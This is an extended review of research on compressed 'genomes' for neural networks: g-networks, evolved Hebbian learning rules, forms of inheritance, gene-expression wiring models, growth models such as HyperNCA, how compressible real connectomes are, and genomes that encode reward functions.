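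A better test would separate the effect of the gait from that of compression. Some uncompressed controllers learned to run normally, and Shuvaev and colleagues could have compared those with the compressed ones under strong gravity. If both recovered equally fast, compression would matter only because it makes a normal gait more likely. Another useful test would be to train a small ordinary network with about 1,240 weights, or to add random noise to the weights of a full-sized network during training. Either change might prevent a gait that depends on finely tuned weights. If the result holds up, a small genome can influence how an agent gets its reward as well as how much it gets.

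### A compressed memory network

Hamidi and colleagues tested a different benefit, resistance to damage. Their networks receive a stream of ones and zeros. In the parity task, the network reports whether the last n bits contain an odd number of ones, for every n from 2 to a maximum N. In the matching task, it reports whether the latest bit is the same as an earlier one. Both tasks get harder as N grows because the network has to remember more bits.

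The network grows one module at a time. A first module of 20 to 80 neurons learns the easiest version, and once its accuracy passes 98 percent, the program freezes its internal connections and adds a copy for the next version. Every module has the same internal connections, but the connections from one module to the next can differ. Hamidi and colleagues either trained these connections directly or had a g-network generate them from the indices of the sending and receiving neurons and the module number. They trained the g-network by gradient descent, passing the error straight back through the generated weights instead of cycling through separate steps as Shuvaev and colleagues did.

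With 80 neurons per module and N at 40, there are 38 sets of connections with 6,400 weights each, or 243,200 weights. A g-network with the dimensions described has roughly 3,000 parameters. About two-thirds of these are in learned lists of ten numbers, one list for each neuron index and each module. The number of lists grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so this genome scales more like the hypernetworks of Ha, Dai and Le than like a g-network with free binary labels. With 20 neurons per module, compression falls from about eightyfold to about eightfold.

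Hamidi and colleagues then added random noise to the connections between modules and measured how many answers remained correct. Large modules withstood more noise with either method, as expected when computation is spread across many neurons. In modules with fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections withstood significantly more noise than the directly trained ones, so the benefit was clearest where the saving in parameters was smallest. Each condition had eight runs, and the pattern was the same for both tasks.

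However, the two methods produce weights of different sizes, and the noise had the same absolute size for both. If the generated weights were larger, the noise would disturb them proportionally less, and part of their robustness would come from their size rather than their regularity. Repeating the test with noise scaled to the weights would settle this.

The generated connections were more regular. The weights between corresponding pairs of neurons hardly correlated from one module to the next after direct training (0.05 to 0.14 on average), but they correlated strongly when a g-network generated them (0.67 to 0.90). Hamidi and colleagues interpret this as a regularizing effect of the bottleneck. Some of the regularity follows from the design, since a small network that receives the module number as one of its inputs will tend to give similar outputs for every module. The regularity also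 suits the parity task, which requires the same operation at each step. HyperNEAT similarly does best on regular problems.

The experiment provides little evidence about skill at birth or performance on new tasks. The output connections still had to be trained in the ordinary way, and a network that tolerates noise in its weights may still perform poorly when its surroundings change. The g-networks also trained less reliably. Depending on their random starting values, some progressed quickly and others stalled for a while before they began to solve the tasks.

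### Genomes that encode learning rules

A genome can also specify how connections change instead of how strong they are at the start. The neuroscientist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved a general version of this rule for every connection in a network. At each time step, the weight between neurons i and j changes by

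Δw = η(A·oᵢ·oⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are the outputs of the sending and receiving neurons, and the genome holds the five coefficients A, B, C, D and η. If A is 1, η is 0.1 and the other three are zero, outputs of 0.5 and 0.8 strengthen the connection by 0.04. If the second output is −0.8, the connection weakens by the same amount. The rule uses only information available at that connection and no reward.

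Each simulated robot began life with new random weights, so it had no skill at birth. Its learning rules then changed the weights in response to signals from its body. A four-legged robot called the ant took 30 to 80 of the 1,000 time steps in its lifetime to settle on weights that let it walk. Evolution selected the rules by how far the robot walked, but the robot never received this score. Najarro and Risi evolved the rules on an undamaged robot and on one with a damaged right front leg, then tested them on a robot with a damaged left front leg.

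| Robot | Present during evolution | Distance with Hebbian rules | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Damaged right front leg | yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Damaged left front leg | no | 452 | 68 |

The fixed weights performed better than the learning rules in familiar bodies but were nearly useless in the new one, where the learning rules could adjust. The learning rules also let the network recover within a few steps after the experimenters set a third of its weights to zero. However, the distances come from the best robots of a single evolutionary run, and results in the new body varied a lot between runs.

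This generalization did not come from compression, because the genome was five times larger than the network it controlled. The network has 12,288 connections, and the genome has five coefficients for each, or 61,440 numbers in total. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) suspected that such a genome might hold separate instructions for every connection rather than general rules for learning. They predicted that robots would adapt better if many connections had to share a few rules.

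When Palm and colleagues gave each connection its own rule, the undamaged robot ant covered a distance of 928. When they allowed only one rule for every 32, 64, 128 or 256 connections, or a single rule for the whole network, it did not learn to walk and stayed within a few units of its starting point. A simulated racing car also failed when connections shared rules. After the planned experiments, the researchers tried other settings and got the ant to 555 at best. Assigning rules to connections at random worked better than the original setup but much worse than giving each connection its own rule.

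The failure does not count against the bottleneck hypothesis, because the robots could not walk even in a familiar body, so the experiment could not test generalization to a new one. Palm and colleagues had to evolve the rules and their assignment to connections at the same time. A rule is hard to improve before it has connections to work on, and there is little basis for assigning connections until the rules do something useful. In their runs, the assignments stayed close to random.

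The genome was also large, because for each connection it stored a separate preference for every available rule. With one rule for every 128 of the 12,288 connections, the 96 rules took only 480 numbers, but the preferences took 12,288 × 96, or about 1.2 million. Palm and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to limit the number of rules, not the number of parameters.

*Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* (Pedersen and Risi, 2021) avoided the problem by starting with one rule per connection and merging similar rules during evolution. This cut the number of rules from 12,288 to 384 and the number of coefficients from 61,440 to 1,920. The resulting robots were also more robust, and Palm and colleagues cite the work as evidence that fewer rules can improve generalization to unfamiliar environments.

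Counting only the coefficients overstates the saving, because the genome must also record which of the 384 rules each connection follows. That takes about 8.6 bits per connection, or 105,000 bits in total, while the rules take about 61,000 bits at ordinary precision. With both included, the genome shrinks roughly twelvefold instead of 32-fold. Saving more would require a compact way to assign the rules, such as by neuron type.

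Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, evolved networks that had to learn from reward which response to give. They compared three encodings, two of which modeled development, including one similar to HyperNEAT. Their results suggest that the developmental encodings produced better learners. The task was simple, but the results support the idea that regular wiring and learning can help each other.

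### Inheriting what a parent learned

The g-networks of Shuvaev and colleagues gave a head start without faster learning, probably because of how they inherit information. Each training cycle writes the p-network's learned weights into the genome. This is Lamarckian transfer, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic but argue that the overall effect is similar to that of Darwinian evolution.

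Their argument relies on the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. If every animal in a population has to learn to avoid a certain predator, those whose genes make this easier to learn will learn it sooner and leave more offspring. Over many generations the animals need less and less practice, until they may avoid the predator from birth. The learned behavior appears to have entered the genome, although no individual passed on what it learned.

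*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) compared these forms of inheritance directly, using another simulated cheetah. In one task, the target speed rose in small steps from one episode to the next. In the other, the cheetah had to run forward in one episode and backward in the next. It could learn within each episode, which lasted 30 simulated seconds.

| Inheritance | Learning during life | What offspring inherit | Rank on speed task | Rank on direction task |
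|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | no | the parent's initial weights | 3 | 2 |
| Baldwinian | yes | the parent's initial weights | 2 | 1 |
| Lamarckian | yes | the weights the parent learned | 1 | 3 |

Lamarckian transfer did best when each target was close to the last, since the weights for one speed were nearly right for the next. When the direction kept reversing, it produced cheetahs that could only run backward, while Baldwinian inheritance produced cheetahs that could quickly learn either direction. There were only one or two runs of each kind on the direction task, but the inherited learning rates fit the same explanation. They evolved to high values under Baldwinian inheritance, around 0.005 to 0.01, but fell to 0.00001 under Lamarckian inheritance, which almost stopped learning.

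Fernando and colleagues also showed that the Baldwin effect can produce a starting point for learning instead of a fixed instinct. They evolved networks that had to fit a different sine wave in each lifetime after seeing ten points on it. No single innate curve can match every wave. The genome encoded the shape common to all the waves, so the evolved networks began life with a curve already shaped like a sine wave. They then adjusted it to the right height and position in five steps of gradient descent.

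In a stable environment, Lamarckian transfer and the Baldwin effect may lead to the same innate skill. But the Baldwin effect works by favoring animals that learn well, and the g-network cycle has no such selection, which weakens the claim that Lamarckian transfer is a harmless shortcut. Shuvaev and colleagues trained each genome on one fixed task and minimized the p-network's error before further training. Because they didn't select for fast learning, the ordinary learning speed of their networks is weak evidence of what natural selection could do with a genome of the same size.

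### Selection for the ability to learn

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026, eLife preprint) removes Lamarckian transfer. In its method, called evolutionary conditioning, the genome is an uncompressed list of all of a network's initial weights. Each network in a generation practices the task by gradient descent, and its score after practice determines whether it becomes a parent. Its offspring inherit the weights it had before practice, with a little random noise, so they inherit nothing it learned.

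The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary gradient descent and ordinary evolution both produced networks that balanced it for the full time. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, networks that had not yet practiced balanced it for 5.3 steps on average, no better than the 6.9 steps of an untrained network. But when Midler and Vazquez tested these networks on 10,000 random positions of the cart and pole, they applied a range of forces close to that of successfully evolved networks. They also chose the same direction as successful networks more often than expected by chance.

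The second task was to learn the attributes of plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for example, the network should answer that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Over 4,000 generations, innate performance, before any practice, again stayed level or got worse. But the networks became much easier to train. Starting from random weights, they needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach over 99 percent accuracy, compared with 148 after 4,000 generations.

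Evolutionary conditioning increased learning speed nearly elevenfold but produced no skill at birth, whereas the g-networks were skilled at birth but learned no faster. In each case the genome supplied what the outer loop had optimized, which was low error before practice for the g-networks and low error after practice for evolutionary conditioning. The speedup also occurred in a genome with no bottleneck, so compression is not necessary for faster learning.

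The conditioned networks also learned in a different order. Ordinary networks first learn to tell plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another. The conditioned networks learned all of these distinctions at the same time. A reviewer whose report accompanies *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* suggests that evolution may have found initial weights that give each item its own pattern of activity, regardless of category. Gradient descent would then only have to associate each pattern with the right attributes, which is much easier. If so, the genome would contain no knowledge of plants and animals, only initial weights that make it easier to memorize each item's attributes.

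The other reviewer questions how much selection contributed to the results. Midler and Vazquez did not run a control in which networks practice briefly, receive some noise and repeat the cycle without selection of parents. Both reviewers also see problems with the scope. Evolution and testing used the same single task, whereas animals inherit preparation for many tasks, and the results may depend heavily on how much practice each generation gets. The networks practiced for 100 passes in each generation, not far below the 148 they eventually needed. eLife's editors called the evidence incomplete and said it was unclear how far the models differed from earlier ones. One reviewer lists work by Fernando and colleagues among similar earlier studies.

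Evolution used about 40 million passes to produce this increase in speed, with 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes for each network. The increase saved roughly 1,450 passes in one lifetime. This isn't an objection to the experiment as a model of nature, because every later generation of a species can benefit from the same evolution. But the genome of an animal with a large brain could not list every initial weight. A closer model would select compressed genomes by how well their networks perform after practice, and would vary the compression ratio to see whether a smaller genome makes learning faster or slower. Shuvaev and colleagues propose a step in this direction, a genome that specifies both the initial wiring and the rules by which it changes.

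## Genomes that encode wiring rules or growth

A CPPN or a g-network outputs the strength of each connection, one pair of neurons at a time. Real genes act less directly, by influencing which kinds of cell develop, where they settle and which molecules they carry on their surfaces. Several groups have built model genomes that work at this level, encoding either which kinds of neuron connect or how a network grows.

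### Gene expression as a wiring rule

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, started from a model of how neurons choose partners. A neuron expresses a gene when that gene is active in it, and two neurons connect if the products of their active genes are compatible. For N neurons and G genes, a table X with N rows and G columns records how strongly each neuron expresses each gene. A second table, O, has G rows and G columns and records how each gene in a sending neuron interacts with each gene in a receiving neuron. The weights are

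W = X O Xᵀ

The weight from neuron i to neuron j is the sum of Xᵢₐ × Oₐᵦ × Xⱼᵦ over every pair of genes a and b.

Suppose there are two genes, A and B. A sender with A and a receiver with B get a contribution of +1, a sender with B and a receiver with A get −1, and the other two pairings contribute nothing. Neurons 1 and 2 express only A, neuron 3 expresses only B, and neuron 4 expresses both:

| Sender | To neuron 1 | To neuron 2 | To neuron 3 | To neuron 4 |
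|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (A) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 (A) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 (B) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neuron 4 (A and B) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 excite neuron 3, which inhibits them, so these two genes produce a feedback loop. If neuron 4 expressed B at half strength, the weight from neuron 1 to neuron 4 would fall to 0.5. The genome has eight numbers in X and four in O, only slightly fewer than the 16 weights they generate. But with 1,000 neurons, 2,004 numbers would generate a million weights. One limitation is that neurons 1 and 2 have identical connections because they express the same genes. Wiring them differently would require another gene or different levels of expression.

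Barabási and colleagues trained X and O by gradient descent, which stands in for natural selection. They first tested a network that connects the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit directly to ten outputs. It has 7,840 weights and reaches 93 percent accuracy with ordinary training. With one gene, the generated network classified nearly 25 percent of digits correctly before any training of its own. Accuracy rose above 80 percent with five genes and reached 93 percent with nine.

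However, nine genes barely compress the network, since they need about 90 percent as many parameters as the weights. Nine would also be enough for any network of this design, because its answer depends only on the differences between its ten outputs. Subtracting one output's weights from the weights of all ten doesn't change the answer, and it leaves only nine sets of weights to specify.

Most of the parameters are in X, which needs a value for every gene in every neuron. A second version avoids this by placing the neurons on a grid. Each gene's expression peaks at one point on the grid and falls with distance d from that point as exp(−(d/σ)²). Three numbers then describe a gene's expression across a whole layer, two for the position of the peak and one for the width σ, regardless of how many neurons the layer has. This version scored above 80 percent on the same task with fewer than 160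 parameters.

It also worked on a network with 784 hidden neurons and about 622,000 weights. With the weights encoded in roughly 156 numbers, a compression ratio of 4,000, the network was over 80 percent accurate. The g-networks had reached about the same accuracy on a similar network at a ratio of 1,038. But Barabási and colleagues also tried an encoding that builds the weights from fixed random patterns, and it did about as well for its size on this network, so MNIST is again a weak test.

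Classifying photographs was harder. Barabási and colleagues used LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, but gave every neuron its own weights because they consider it unbiological to reuse one filter across an image. A genome with as many parameters as the standard LeNet-5 produced a network that scored 52.5 percent on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 50.6 percent for the standard network. Both scores are well below the 76 percent that Shuvaev and colleagues got with a smaller genome and a deeper network.

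The same study also optimized compressed genomes for learning instead of skill at birth. In each round, the network trained for two steps of gradient descent on one example each of five handwritten characters from various alphabets, then classified new examples. The outer loop adjusted the genome to reduce the error after those two steps. The test used characters that were not used to train the genome, and chance accuracy was 20 percent.

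| Genome | Compression ratio | Accuracy after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct list of initial weights | 1 | 89.5% |
| Gene expression listed for each neuron | 10 | 90.5% |
| Gene expression listed for each neuron | 25 | 89.3% |
| Gene expression set by position | 500 | 86.1% |
| Gene expression set by position | 1,000 | 83.2% |

A genome of about 1,200 numbers preserved most of the ability to learn from one example. As genome training continued, the direct list began to overfit and lost accuracy on new characters, while the compressed genomes did not. This supports the idea that the bottleneck acts as a regularizer, though the best compressed genome was only one percentage point ahead, and stronger compression reduced accuracy overall.

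### Connection probabilities between cell types

In these experiments, one genome always produces the same network. In *A new framework for modeling innate capabilities* (2024), Stöckl, Lang and colleagues instead use a "probabilistic skeleton", which specifies only how likely two neurons are to connect, given their types and the distance between their cell bodies. The connections are then drawn at random from these probabilities during development, so every individual gets a different network.

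Their networks consist of spiking neurons, which signal in brief pulses as real neurons do. Some excite other neurons and the rest inhibit them. Without learning, the networks could recognize particular patterns of input in space and time, control movement and generate patterns of activity. Lachi and colleagues note that gradient descent could not train the original model because it was not differentiable, so Stöckl and colleagues used an evolutionary method to find the probabilities.

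Random wiring can give reliable results because the number of inputs a neuron receives varies proportionally less when there are more possible senders. If a neuron connects to each of 100 possible senders with probability 0.3, it gets 30 inputs on average, with a typical deviation of about 4.6, or 15 percent. With 10,000 possible senders, it gets 3,000 on average, with a typical deviation of about 46, or 1.5 percent. The total input is then nearly the same in every individual, even though the particular connections differ. *Structural and functional properties of a probabilistic model of neuronal connectivity*, which models a simple locomotor circuit from biological data, likewise notes that in most species individuals have different wiring, yet most of them can do the same things.

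Stöckl and colleagues found that their method needs a substantial number of neuron types. *How can neuromorphic hardware attain brain-like functional capabilities?* (Maass, 2023) explains what different types can do in the cortex, whose repeating local circuits contain more than 100 of them. One type of inhibitory neuron can silence selected excitatory neurons, and another blocks both activity and learning in particular branches of a neuron. A third type inhibits the first two, which lets the excitatory neurons fire or learn again. A model with a single inhibitory type could not separate these roles.

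The number of parameters depends on the number of neuron types, not the number of neurons. With t types there are t² ordered pairs, so 100 types need 10,000 basic connection probabilities, plus whatever describes the effect of distance. At 32 bits each, the probabilities take 320,000 bits, and even the worm's genome could hold hundreds of times that much. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* proposes compressing the table further by giving each type a short list of gene values, much as Barabási and colleagues did for single neurons. With ten genes, the 10,000 probabilities would shrink to 2,100 numbers: 1,000 for senders, 1,000 for receivers and 100 for interactions between genes.

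### Random variation between individuals

If development is partly random, a genome specifies a range of possible brains, and evolution acts on how well the whole range performs. Lachi and colleagues argue that this randomness can be an advantage. Their stochastic genomic bottleneck, a random alternative to the g-networks, draws each weight from a distribution that depends on the types of the two neurons it connects. They tested it on the image tasks and on simulated bodies.

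Lachi and colleagues compared the random networks with an ordinary trained controller for the four-legged ant and the running cheetah. With as many cell types as neurons, and so no compression, newly generated networks earned about 75 percent of the ordinary controller's reward with the ant and 45 percent with the cheetah. As the number of cell types fell from 128, reward declined gradually, then dropped steeply at around 16 types.

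Most surprisingly, random networks in the ant task scored substantially higher on average than the "mean network", which sets every weight to the average value in the genome. This can happen when the mean lies between several good solutions, just as the midpoint between two valleys can be the top of a hill. Lachi and colleagues argue mathematically that their training method tends to lead to such points.

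But the result does not show that random wiring beats precise wiring. Training scored only randomly drawn networks, so it did not reward a good mean network. A fairer comparison would be with a genome of the same size trained to produce a single network. The ordinary controller, which had no randomness, did better than the random networks even when both were uncompressed.

Another argument is that variety protects a population when conditions change. Suppose half of all years favor animals good on rough ground and the other half favor animals good on steps. A favored animal leaves 1.8 offspring on average, and the other kind leaves 0.2. A genome that produces only one kind multiplies by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 over one good year and one bad one, and soon dies out. A genome that produces both kinds in equal numbers averages one offspring per animal every year and survives. Because the difference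 is not inherited, the next generation again contains both kinds.

This benefit requires a trade-off, in which animals that do badly in one setting do well in another. Lachi and colleagues generated networks for 100 ants from one genome and tested them with normal and lengthened legs. The same networks tended to do well with both (a correlation of 0.64), so some were better walkers overall. The researchers also generated 100 controllers for a simulated robot called ANYmal and tested them on rough ground and on stairs. Performance on the two terrains was almost uncorrelated (0.065). Some controllers were good on only one terrain, but a trade-off would have made the correlation negative. The article is inconsistent about whether the genome had trained on all terrains or only on stairs, so it is unclear how unfamiliar the rough ground was. The experiment shows that one genome can produce varied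 abilities. Testing whether this variety helps a population survive would require simulating many generations in changing surroundings.

Random differences affect real animals. Lachi and colleagues cite research finding that chance variation in the wiring of one group of neurons contributes to how individual fruit flies orient toward objects. In nine-banded armadillos, which give birth to genetically identical quadruplets, small random differences in gene activity early in development have lasting effects.

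### Networks that grow

These models all start with neurons already in place and specify how to connect them, so none simulates growth. In an embryo, cells divide, move and respond to their neighbors, and no cell has information about the whole brain. Researchers use growth models to test whether local rules of this kind can build a working network.

One approach uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update their states by the same rule, based only on their neighbors. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. *HyperNCA* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2022) starts with a three-dimensional grid of random numbers, applies the rule for a fixed number of steps, and uses the final numbers as the weights of a controller. The rule is the genome, and an evolutionary algorithm improves it based on how well the controller performs.

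Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, grow the neurons as well. Development starts from a single neuron or a minimal network. Every neuron contains a copy of the same program and a list of numbers describing its state. In each cycle, neurons exchange information with their neighbors and update their states. The program then determines which neurons divide, and each new neuron connects to its parent and its parent's neighbors. Finally, the program sets the weight of each connection from the states of the two neurons it joins.

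| Growth model and task | Numbers in the genome | Connections in the grown network | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNCA, four-legged robot | 314 | 1,792 | 1,192 |
| HyperNCA, same robot, deeper network | 548 | 22,960 | 1,075 |
| HyperNCA, landing a spacecraft | 226 | 288 | 252 (200 needed) |
| Developmental program, balancing a pole | 162 | 33 | 500 (the maximum) |
| Developmental program, landing a spacecraft | 868 | 78 | 116 (200 needed) |

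HyperNCA achieved some compression on a task that scored a robot by how far it walked. With 314 parameters, it outscored a conventional hypernetwork with 704 parameters, which scored 1,078, but a conventional hypernetwork with 5,280 parameters passed 1,400. The 42-fold compression of the deeper network is less impressive, because the extra layers did not make the robot walk any farther.

In both control tasks, the developmental program's genome was several times larger than the network it grew, so it achieved no compression. A second version, trained by gradient descent, used 13,739 parameters to grow a network of 98 neurons that recognized small images of digits with 93 percent accuracy. That network would have fewer than 5,000 weights even if every pair of neurons were connected. Because every neuron runs the same program, longer growth could in principle produce a network larger than its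 genome. In the spacecraft task, however, the gradient-trained version's score peaked at 130 with 37 neurons and fell to 110 with 77.

A growth rule can keep changing a controller after building it, which a fixed set of weights cannot do. HyperNCA evolved a single rule of 1,480 numbers that grew a controller for an intact robot in 10 steps. Another 20 steps of the same rule turned this into a controller for a robot with one damaged front leg and one damaged back leg, and 20 more adapted it to two damaged front legs. With the controller grown for each body, the robot walked between 1,266 and 1,343 units. With the third controller in the intact body, it walked only 13. The rule therefore produced three controllers in a fixed order. Switching between them required no experience of the new body, but the damage had to come in that order.

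Later models add more of the chemistry. In Glybovets and Medvid's *MorphoNAS* (2025), a single cell releases chemicals that spread across a grid and inhibit one another. Where a chemical passes a threshold set by the genome, cells divide or turn into neurons, and the neurons send out fibers toward higher concentrations. The initial weight of a connection is c/(1 + d), where c is the concentration at the receiving neuron and d is the distance. Evolutionary search produced genomes that grew networks of six or seven neurons able to balance a pole. It also produced genomes that reproduced the number of neurons, connections and neurons without inputs in every target network of 8 to 31 neurons, though many different wirings share the same three counts.

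A follow-up, *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), found competent networks 8.4 times as often among grown networks as among randomly wired ones. It did not compare growth with NEAT or HyperNEAT, so any good indirect encoding might give the same advantage. In *Structure as Computation* (2026), simulated development produced a network of 85 mature neurons that performed at chance on MNIST before training, so growth alone had given it no skill at the task. One pass through the training images raised its accuracy to about 92 percent. A trained network with no hidden neurons reaches 93 percent, so this score is weak evidence that the grown wiring helped.

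These studies score a network only after it has grown, except for the one in which a robot with three bodies had to walk at three stages. Young animals, however, have to behave while their brains are still growing. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) added age as an input to a HyperNEAT genome, which then generated different connections as the network gained neurons and changed shape. The simulated animals had to turn with a moving pattern or swim toward a light. Genomes evolved at only the youngest or only the oldest age usually failed at other ages, but those evolved at three ages often performed well at the ages in between. Fehrman and colleagues, rather than the genome, specified when each neuron appeared, where it was and how quickly it responded.

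### How compressible real wiring is

These models can succeed only if useful wiring is regular, and maps of real nervous systems provide a partial test. Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, losslessly compressed wiring maps from four species. They started with a code that treats connections as random, then tested whether three kinds of pattern could shorten the description: neurons with many more connections than others, pairs of neurons connected in both directions, and recurring circuits of three to five neurons, called motifs.

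The random code needs log₂ C bits, where C is the number of ways to place the observed number of connections among all the possible pairs. This makes it possible to express the savings as percentages:

| Wiring map | Neurons | Bits under the random code | Bits saved in total | Part saved by motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, head ganglia at hatching | 187 | about 5,800 | 354 (6%) | none |
| Worm, head ganglia of one adult | 222 | about 14,100 | 1,428 (10%) | none |
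| Worm, nervous system | 309 | about 19,000 | 2,167 (11%) | 286 |
| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 2,952 | about 852,000 | 149,521 (18%) | 28,793 |
| Adult fruit fly, right mushroom body | 4,513 | about 1,930,000 | 429,773 (22%) | 13,657 |

Bénichou and colleagues found no motifs in the head ganglia, the clusters of neurons that form the worm's brain, at any of the ages they examined from hatching to adulthood. They did find the other two kinds of pattern there, and they found motifs in the larger map that includes more of the worm's sensory and motor neurons. The most compressible map in the collection, which covers a region of the adult fly's brain that processes smells, shrank by only about 38 percent, far less than the genomic bottleneck requires.

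These figures measure the information needed to copy a wiring map exactly, so they do not show that brains lack compact wiring rules. Suppose a genome specifies that neurons of type A connect to neurons of type B with probability 0.1, among 1,000 possible connections. Listing the connections in one animal takes about 469 bits, and no code can do much better on average, because chance determined which ones formed. The genome only has to specify the probability. A very short rule can therefore produce a nearly incompressible wiring map.

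The code also had no information about any neuron's type, position or gene expression, which the wiring rules in these models depend on. Barabási and colleagues cite studies that used such information. An earlier form of their model predicted rules for the worm's electrical synapses, and similar methods have inferred rules for other connections in worms and flies. The most relevant experiment would measure how much of the wiring that individuals share can be predicted by rules based on neuron type and position, and test whether networks redrawn from those rules still produce the animal's behavior.

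Genetic rules may also specify only part of the wiring, with the brain's own activity shaping the rest. Barabási and colleagues describe how gradients of molecules lay out a rough map from the eye to a region of the midbrain, which spontaneous activity refines before the eyes open. In ferrets, however, visual neurons come to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles before the eyes open, even when experimenters silence this activity.

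### A generative model instead of a blueprint

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) give three reasons why the common comparison of the genome to a blueprint fails. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the body. A blueprint shows the finished object without explaining how to build it. It also fixes the details, whereas genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still differ.

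They propose that the genome is a generative model, by analogy with a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder. The network's encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder expands the list into a picture. After training on pictures of horses, the network can produce pictures of new horses. A latent variable seldom corresponds to a single feature such as a leg, and each specifies a range of values instead of an exact one. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables and development is the decoder. The genome would then encode what members of a species have in common, and each animal would be a new example.

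The stochastic genomic bottleneck fits this description closely, since its genome stores averages and spreads from which development samples each brain. The analogy is weaker for evolution. An encoder computes a compressed form of a picture, but evolution cannot translate an animal's body or brain back into DNA. It can only keep or discard random changes. Mitchell and Cheney list as an open question how evolution assigns credit for a success to particular parts of a genome.

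They also point out that an embryo has to build its own decoder. As cells divide and specialize, they change which genes are accessible, which affects how later cells respond to the same DNA. HyperNCA applies one fixed rule at every step, and the g-networks rely on a decoder that researchers wrote. Besides its DNA sequence, a fertilized egg inherits a working cell, and proteins packaged with the DNA leave some genes accessible and others closed off.

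## Encoding motivation instead of behavior

A genome can get an animal to eat without specifying how to find food. It can make certain outcomes rewarding and leave the animal to learn which actions lead to them. For example, one chick might hatch with a reflex to peck at small, pale, round objects. Another might peck at anything at first, but the taste of grain triggers a reward signal in its brain, which makes it more likely to repeat what it has just done. Both chicks may soon be eating grain, but the second chick's genome specifies which taste is rewarding rather than what to peck at.

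### Four things a genome can carry

The reflex is a policy, a mapping from what an agent perceives to what it does. The taste for grain belongs to a reward function, which scores outcomes and so shapes what an agent learns to pursue. A genome can also carry starting weights or the learning rule by which experience adjusts them.

| What the genome carries | In the chick | What is left to experience |
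|---|---|---|
| Policy | A fixed reflex to peck at small, pale, round objects | Nothing |
| Starting weights | A rough tendency to peck at small objects | Better aim, and which objects to leave alone |
| Learning rule | Connections that were active just before a reward signal grow stronger | All behavior (something else must determine what triggers the signal) |
| Reward function | The taste of grain triggers the signal | Where grain is and how to get it |

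These categories can overlap. The same weights are a policy if they never change and starting weights if learning changes them. A reward function has no effect unless the animal can also learn or plan.

In all the models described so far, the experimenters, not the genome, decided what counted as success. HyperNEAT's CPPNs and the seed lists for Atari players specify policies, the g-networks specify starting weights good enough to serve as a policy from birth, and the Hebbian genomes of Najarro and Risi specify learning rules. Shuvaev and colleagues kept the rewards for BeamRider and the running cheetah outside the genome, so their results are about how much behavior, not motivation, a small genome can specify.

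### Rewards and goals

A reward function also differs from the goals an animal acquires. Suppose a farmer brings grain every morning in a blue bowl. A chick that finds grain rewarding will learn to run to the bowl, and perhaps toward the sound of the farmer's boots, though its genome contains nothing about bowls or boots. A chick with the same genome that grew up under a hedge would learn to scratch among dead leaves instead. If the farmer then fills the bowl with gravel, the first chick will still run to it.

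Psychologists call the taste of grain a primary reward and the sight of the bowl a secondary reward, one that has become rewarding because it predicts a primary one. In reinforcement learning, secondary rewards correspond to the value function, the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. The BeamRider genome encoded such estimates but not the scoring rule they were based on, much as if a chick hatched already inclined to run to blue bowls.

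A primary reward does not have to satisfy a bodily need. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Secondary rewards lose their force unless the primary reward keeps following them, but exploring stays rewarding even when no food follows. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring brings other rewards. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made curiosity a primary reward.

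### Genes for evaluation

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation in which genes specified both a policy and a motive. Their article left out the learning rates and many other details, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation with public code in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In their version, agents live on a 100 × 100 grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls, and carnivores that hunt them. Agents reproduce when they gather enough energy, without being assigned a fitness score.

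Each agent has two small networks. The action network receives 28 numbers about the agent's surroundings and its own condition, and chooses a move. The evaluation network receives the same 28 numbers and outputs a single number E, which rates the current situation. An agent inherits both networks, but its evaluation network stays fixed for life, while its action network learns from changes in the rating:

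r = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

A positive r makes the agent more likely to repeat its move in similar situations, and a negative r makes it less likely. An agent whose evaluation network gives high ratings near plants will therefore learn to approach plants. If the network gives high ratings near carnivores, the agent will learn to approach them and will probably leave few offspring.

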